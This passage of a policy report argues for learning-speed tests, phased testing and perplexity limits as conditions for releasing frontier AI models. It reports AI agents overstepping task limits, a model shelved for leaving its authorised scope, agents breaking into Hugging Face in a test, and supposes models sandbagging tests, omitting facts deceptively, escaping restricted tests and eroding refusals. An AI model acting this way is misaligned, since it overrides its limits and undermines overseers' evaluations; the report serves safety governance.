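Anthropic's benchmark results for Mythos Preview don't include a learning test either. They cover coding, mathematics, scientific questions, web research, reading charts and using a computer. ARC-AGI-3 had been public for only two weeks when Anthropic published the results, so its absence isn't surprising.

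None of this rules out that the companies ran learning tests internally. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index are internal, and Anthropic doesn't list them all. OpenAI probably knew Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score before the launch, because the Foundation needed access to the model to test it, and someone at OpenAI may have taken the score into account. But by 7 August, OpenAI had decided to tighten its controls because of Astra's cybersecurity results. Those results would have been reason enough for the later restrictions.

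Both companies recognised the more general problem that a model may be more capable than their tests showed. OpenAI warns that longer runs, further training or different software could reveal abilities it hadn't observed. Anthropic's outside testers described their results as a lower bound. Both companies tried to limit the problem through elicitation, but neither published an estimate of how much its model might improve through experience after release.

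### Later releases

On 22 September, OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models, to Astra's system card. It put both below the Critical level in cybersecurity because Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna did worse. It didn't give Luna the four Critical-level biology tests because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the easier ones. This reasoning assumes that a model with less skill also has less potential to acquire it. That is probably true of a smaller model from the same family, but OpenAI published no learning test to confirm it.

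A week later, OpenAI released dots, agents based on Astra that work continuously for a user. Each dot has its own cloud computer and can handle recurring work, so it has more opportunity to build on earlier experience than an ordinary chat session does. OpenAI tested whether this made the agents behave worse. In one test, a dot did a series of tasks whose limits often changed without notice. Reviewers flagged moderate overstepping in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten.

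OpenAI relied on its earlier assessment of Astra's dangerous capabilities. That makes little difference in cybersecurity, where Astra was already at the highest level. In biology, Astra was below the Critical level, but an agent that kept useful notes for weeks might do better than the model did in a single test. A learning test with and without those notes would show whether this is a real concern.

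OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it behaved in tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes how the company dropped a public release planned for October after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. A learning test wouldn't have measured this behaviour.

Google also limited early access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Argon's official ARC-AGI-3 score came almost two weeks later, so the score is unlikely to have been the reason for the limit.

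## Making a learning test a condition of release

Many AI developers already have written rules for holding back a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' policies as of December 2025. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, and nine give conditions for stopping a planned release. METR also lists the threats each policy covers, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. It doesn't list learning speed for any of the twelve, though companies may have changed their policies since.

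A learning test could fit into these rules without much rewriting. According to METR, xAI and Magic already rely heavily on benchmark scores. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has developers define levels of risk by capability, and lets them add "other suitable metrics". *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, favors capability thresholds over limits on computing power because capabilities are more directly linked to harm. But it warns that capability thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after release.

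A framework on METR's website for developers whose models are behind the frontier comes closer to a general trigger for stricter testing. Under its lighter rules, a model counts as safe to release only if it stays below a "General Capability Threshold" and meets other conditions. A rise in general ability can therefore lead to stricter testing before anyone has found a dangerous skill. A learning score could serve the same purpose, though the threshold concerns general ability rather than learning.

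### The argument for a hold

Epoch AI's July report on its board-game benchmark contains most of an argument for such a rule:

1. Tests before release measure the skills a model has at the time.
2. A model that learns quickly can gain other skills after release.
3. Fast learning in unfamiliar games predicts fast learning in harmful fields.
4. A jump in learning-test scores is therefore a reason to delay release.

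Epoch AI doesn't go as far as the fourth step, which also assumes that the developer can do something useful with the extra time.

One objection is that good testers already give a model time to learn. Astra spent 29 hours on its first browser attack, so the result included whatever it learned along the way. Long tests like this narrow the gap between a model's tested skill and its later skill, but a released model may get months of practice with many users. Testers also look only for skills they have thought of. In *Your Evals Will Break and You Won't See It Coming*, Wang imagines a model that steers conversations by leaving out facts. Honesty tests that check whether each statement is true would miss this.

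It is less certain that a model can gain much after release, because its weights normally stay fixed. If the developer changes them, it can test the new version before releasing it. However, users can save a model's notes and pass them on. In unofficial results, Grok 4.6 did far better on the public ARC-AGI-3 games when Agno gave it knowledge from GPT-5.6's play.

Learning also requires practice with feedback, which is much easier to get in some fields than in others. An attacker can try to break into a private copy of a program thousands of times and see immediately what worked. An experiment with a pathogen needs a laboratory and may take weeks. That delay protects against slow learners more than fast ones, so efficient learning would matter more in biology than in hacking. If each experiment took two weeks, a model that needed 50 attempts would take almost two years, while one that needed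 five would take ten weeks.

The weakest step is inferring from a model's game results how well it would learn harmful skills. Games have fixed rules and clear results, and developers can train a model on the genre. Astra scored far higher than its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3 but clearly improved on only one of four biology tests. Its hacking skills improved sharply, though, so the evidence is mixed. Epoch AI's view that games are a reasonable proxy is plausible but needs testing.

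Researchers could test whether the models that learn fastest in games also learn fastest in harmful fields by having them learn harmless skills from those fields, such as using an invented network protocol or predicting how a harmless microbe grows. They would need a lot of models. With ten, a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89, so there might be no relationship. Until someone does this work, a high score on games is a good reason to run more tests in harmful fields, but weak evidence of danger by itself.

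Delaying a release keeps the model from defenders as well as attackers, and a three-month delay makes the model no safer unless someone uses the time to test it or improve its safeguards. Any delay therefore needs a list of work to complete and a condition for ending it.

A sensible rule would set one threshold for how fast a model learns and another for how much faster it learns than the previous model. Two models that learn equally fast are equally worrying, even if one follows a slow predecessor and the other a fast one, so it isn't obvious why a large increase should matter more than a high score. But after a large increase, the developer's experience with earlier models is a poorer guide to what users will do with the new one.

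### What the rule would specify

The evaluator would make new games with hidden rules after the developer had finished training the model. People would play the games to confirm that the rules can be discovered. Because a commercial model usually runs on its developer's servers, the evaluator would have to treat the games as exposed after the test and make new ones for the next model. The previous model would also play the new games, so that the two models could be compared fairly.

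ARC-AGI-3's squared efficiency score is a poor choice for a release test because a model can score low either by finishing games slowly or by failing to finish them. The share of games finished is easier to interpret. The evaluator should also report the result of the first play, the learning gain over repeated plays, and how many plays the model needed to reach the human baseline.

At least three harnesses would be useful: a minimal one that is the same for every developer, the developer's own, and one that lets the model write code and keep files. The minimal harness would help in comparing developers, but the release decision should use the highest result from any harness, because users could get the same performance. For a release rule, the EBR-bench auditors' worry about underestimating models matters more than Epoch AI's aim of testing them as users find them.

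The human baseline would come from people who are new to the games and get the same instructions and number of plays as the model. The evaluator should base their pay on whatever the test scores. A threshold such as "finishes as many games as the median person" would keep roughly the same meaning when the games change, unlike a fixed percentage. The developer has to commit to the threshold before seeing the results, since it will be tempted to change it once a launch date depends on the outcome.

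Crossing the line would have consequences in stages:

| Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The model stays below both lines | The usual dangerous-capability tests decide the release |
| The model crosses either line | The developer repeats those tests after giving the model long practice |
| Practice improves a harmful skill, but it stays below the capability threshold | Limited access and regular retests |
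| Practice takes the skill past the capability threshold | No release until the safeguards for that threshold are in place |

The release decision would depend mostly on the repeat tests. The tester would let the model practise a harmful skill in a secure environment, perhaps for a hundred hours, and keep its notes between attempts. If the invented scores for models A and B at the start of this report measured a harmful skill, the developer could release A under ordinary safeguards but would have to treat B as having crossed the threshold.

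This design answers much of the objection about games, because a game score only determines which models get the longer, more expensive tests, not whether a model is released. A developer that could give every model a hundred hours of practice at every harmful skill would need the games only as a warning about skills nobody had thought to test.

The hold should probably also cover internal deployment, at least for agents with wide access. A model can get plenty of practice on a developer's own systems, and Anthropic's staff discovered the worst behaviour of early Mythos Preview versions only by using them.

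### A line at 80%

If OpenAI had agreed to hold back any model that scored 80% or more on ARC-AGI-3, the choice of harness would have determined whether it could release Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. Reasoning effort would not have changed the outcome with either harness, because all six Standard scores were below 80% and all six Provider Adapter scores were above it.

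A release condition would also have changed what OpenAI wanted from the test. In July, OpenAI complained that the official harness made its model look worse than it was. If a release depended on the result, a developer would have a reason to defend whichever harness gave the lower score, so the rule has to specify the harnesses in advance and count the highest result.

Counting the highest result would have put Astra's release on hold. Further hacking tests might not have changed much, since OpenAI had already given Astra its highest rating in cybersecurity. Long practice in biology would have been more informative, because Astra was below the Critical level there and OpenAI had less evidence about how much Astra could improve with experience.

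The same threshold would soon have stopped being useful. GPT-6.1 Sol and several later models scored above 96%, so each would also have triggered a hold. This is acceptable if a hold means a few weeks of extra tests, but not if it means no release. Since these scores are so close to 100%, the benchmark could hardly detect another jump.

### Eighteen games out of thirty

Now suppose an evaluator makes 30 new games, sets the line at 70% and finds that the model finishes 18 of them, or 60%. The model seems to have passed. But another set of 30 games might have given a different result, so the evaluator needs a range. The Wilson interval is a standard one for a share p of n games:

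(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. With p = 0.6 and n = 30, this gives (0.664 ± 0.187) / 1.128, or about 42% to 75%. The interval includes the 70% line, so the test hasn't shown whether the model is above or below it.

A cautious rule would release the model only if the whole interval was below the line, and a lenient one would hold it back only if the whole interval was above. Only the lenient rule would release this model, so the developer has to choose a rule before the test. With 100 games, the same 60% would give an interval of about 50% to 69%, and both rules would release the model. If each attempt took 7.4 minutes, the median in the ARC Prize Foundation's study, having ten people play each of the 100 games would take about 123 hours in total.

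A simple cutoff of 21 games out of 30 would produce both false alarms and misses. A model that could finish 60% of all such games would reach 21 by luck about 18% of the time, and one that could finish 80% would fall short about 6% of the time. Counting a model's best result from three harnesses makes false alarms more common. If the three results were independent, the false alarm rate would rise from 18% to 44%, although the real figure would be lower because the model plays the same games each time.

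Detecting a jump is easier if the old and new models play the same games. Suppose the old model finished 12 games and the new one 18. If the new model finished the same 12 and six others, all six differences favour the new model, and a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If it instead finished ten games that the old model had failed and failed four that the old model had finished, the totals would be the same, but a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance about 18% of the time.

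All these calculations treat the games as independent. If several games share a mechanic, a model that learns that mechanic may finish them all, so 30 games may provide less evidence than 30 independent games would.

### False alarms and missed dangers

A model can also cross the threshold for reasons that have little to do with its general ability to learn. Its developer may have trained it on similar games, or the scoring may make gradual progress look like a sudden rise. Wang cites 2023 research that found this effect in tests that give credit only for completely correct answers. When researchers gave partial credit, many of the apparent jumps became smooth curves. The repeat tests limit the damage from such false alarms, because a model that only learned to play games shouldn't improve much at hacking or biology.

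Missed dangers are harder to correct than false alarms because a low score leads to no further investigation. A model that can learn quickly may still score low if the testers fail to draw out its ability, or if it recognises the test and does badly on purpose.

Even a perfectly accurate learning test would miss models that are dangerous but don't learn fast. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what it could already do, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. A slow learner may also become dangerous if it gets enough practice, or if someone trains its published weights on a harmful skill. A good result on a learning test should therefore never excuse a model from any other test or count as a reason to release it, though a bad result can be a reason to hold it back.

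### Testing in phases during training

A test just before release may come too late if a model becomes dangerous during training. Testing it can then be risky, because many tests let the model run programs or write text for people to read. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

Phased testing is meant to reduce this risk by starting with tests that give the model almost no way to affect anything. For example, the developer could ask 100 hard multiple-choice questions and block every output except A, B, C and D. An alarming score would be a reason to pause before giving the model more freedom. Otherwise, the developer would move on to slightly less restricted tests. The most restricted tests also need few resources, so the developer could repeat them throughout training and run the more demanding ones only when the results changed.

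A learning test would suit an early phase. Some games need only a few keys, so a harness could block all other output from the model. The evaluator could compare versions of the model from different stages of training and notice a jump in learning speed months before the planned release. But a restricted harness may underestimate the model, as the Standard harness did with Astra. The developer would have to accept a low estimate at first, then let the model use notes and code in later phases if the early results were not alarming.

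Like other tests, phased testing can miss abilities that a model hides. It also can't protect against a model capable enough to escape even the most restricted test, although that is a much more remote worry.

### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a trigger that doesn't involve giving the model tasks at all. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually come next are x₁ to x_N, then

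log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

The perplexity is e raised to this number. A perplexity of 2 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI measures perplexity on the base model, which is the model after its initial training on large amounts of text (pretraining) and before further training for particular uses.

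The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises the abilities that OpenAI connects with different scores. The middle column gives perplexities on the assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
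| about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further abilities that OpenAI expects but can't name |

Pachocki acknowledges that it was hard to predict which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks developers may not be testing for them yet. He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning.

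His reasoning resembles the case for a learning test, because both use a general measure to warn of skills that specific tests would miss. But perplexity concerns abilities that a better base model may already have, while a learning test concerns those a model could acquire later. The two overlap somewhat. The Free Press Journal notes that GPT-3 could learn tasks from a few examples in its prompt, one of the abilities that OpenAI says appeared as prediction improved.

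The limit could become relevant soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's scores for its models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the recent one. The exact pace is uncertain because the recent line covers less than a year and OpenAI's test data come from its own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

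### What perplexity would miss

Mint's *Explained* lists four weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. Developers use different data, perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, it doesn't measure progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows its lowest possible value. The last weakness matters because small improvements near that minimum might bring large gains in ability. A limit that seemed only slightly too loose could then allow much more capable models than its designers intended.

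Even with the same test data, different developers' scores may not be directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total log error of 200. If one splits the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 250, their errors per token are 1.0 and 0.8, so the second looks much better. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would solve this, and OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment wasn't difficult.

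Deliberate cheating is a harder problem. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, however capable it is otherwise. A developer close to the limit could look for a subtler way to worsen its model's score without making the model less useful. Davidmanheim agrees this is possible but thinks most other measures would be easier to manipulate.

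The omission of later training may be the most serious problem. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. To estimate how much a perplexity limit would slow progress, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's Epoch Capabilities Index from two things:

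index = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The yearly improvement among models with the same perplexity, c, was 6.9 points, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. Capability therefore rose about 52% as fast when perplexity stayed the same (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), so a limit would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models. Developers who couldn't improve pretraining would probably put more effort into everything else.

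A learning test would cover some of what perplexity leaves out. Astra has the same weights in both ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, so its perplexity can't explain why the two scores differ so much. But perplexity needs no games, harness or human baseline, and the developer can measure it before the model can act as an agent. The developer could use both, running an early learning test if perplexity falls by an unusually large amount.

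The proposal is still far from a working rule. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki didn't set a first limit or date, and that Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as saying that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Any rule based on a learning test would have to specify these too.

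Some critics would rather not tie limits to a model's capability. Replying to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that developers would keep making algorithmic progress while a limit was in force and might advance very suddenly once it ended. He prefers caps on computing power or, failing that, delays before deployment. His objection applies less to a hold meant to make one release safer than to a limit meant to slow the whole industry.

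### If the weights keep learning

The rule so far assumes that users get the model the evaluator tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers a model whose weights change continuously as people use it. Test results for such a model would start to go out of date on the day of release.

Its main example is an invented coding assistant called CodeBot, which becomes more useful to attackers in two ways without anyone having to intend it. Security researchers discuss software flaws with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it gradually gets better at exploiting such flaws. Other users object when it refuses a request, and because most of them turn out to have a good reason, CodeBot learns that it should usually give in when someone objects.

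A developer can delete a harmful document from a model's notes but has no reliable way to remove one piece of knowledge from its weights. New learning may also overwrite the training that made the model refuse harmful requests. Ordinary learning tests wouldn't detect this, so retests would have to cover the model's behaviour as well as its skills.

A learning test would become more useful in this situation because it could help determine how long a release decision stays valid. If a model's harmful skill is below the threshold and rises steadily with use, then

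time to threshold = (threshold − tested skill) / gain per month

Suppose the threshold is 50, the model scored 30 before release, and practice tests suggest a gain of 4 points a month. The model would reach the threshold in (50 − 30)/4 = 5 months. At the same rate, a model that scored 48 would reach it in about two weeks. Learning may not be steady, so the developer should retest well before the calculated date. The Initiative similarly suggests that regulators have developers report how long an evaluation remains valid.

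It also suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the tested version before it is evaluated again, logging what the model has learned, and keeping safety behaviour and new learning in separate parts of the model. It says that none of these ideas is fully developed. If a model that learns from everything it does is tested often, it could learn to pass the tests. The evaluator could avoid this by testing a separate copy and deleting it afterwards.

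The Initiative thought in January 2026 that continual learning at this scale was still fairly far off for frontier models. A developer that adopts continual learning will need to keep the last version that passed every test, so it can return users to that version if a retest fails.
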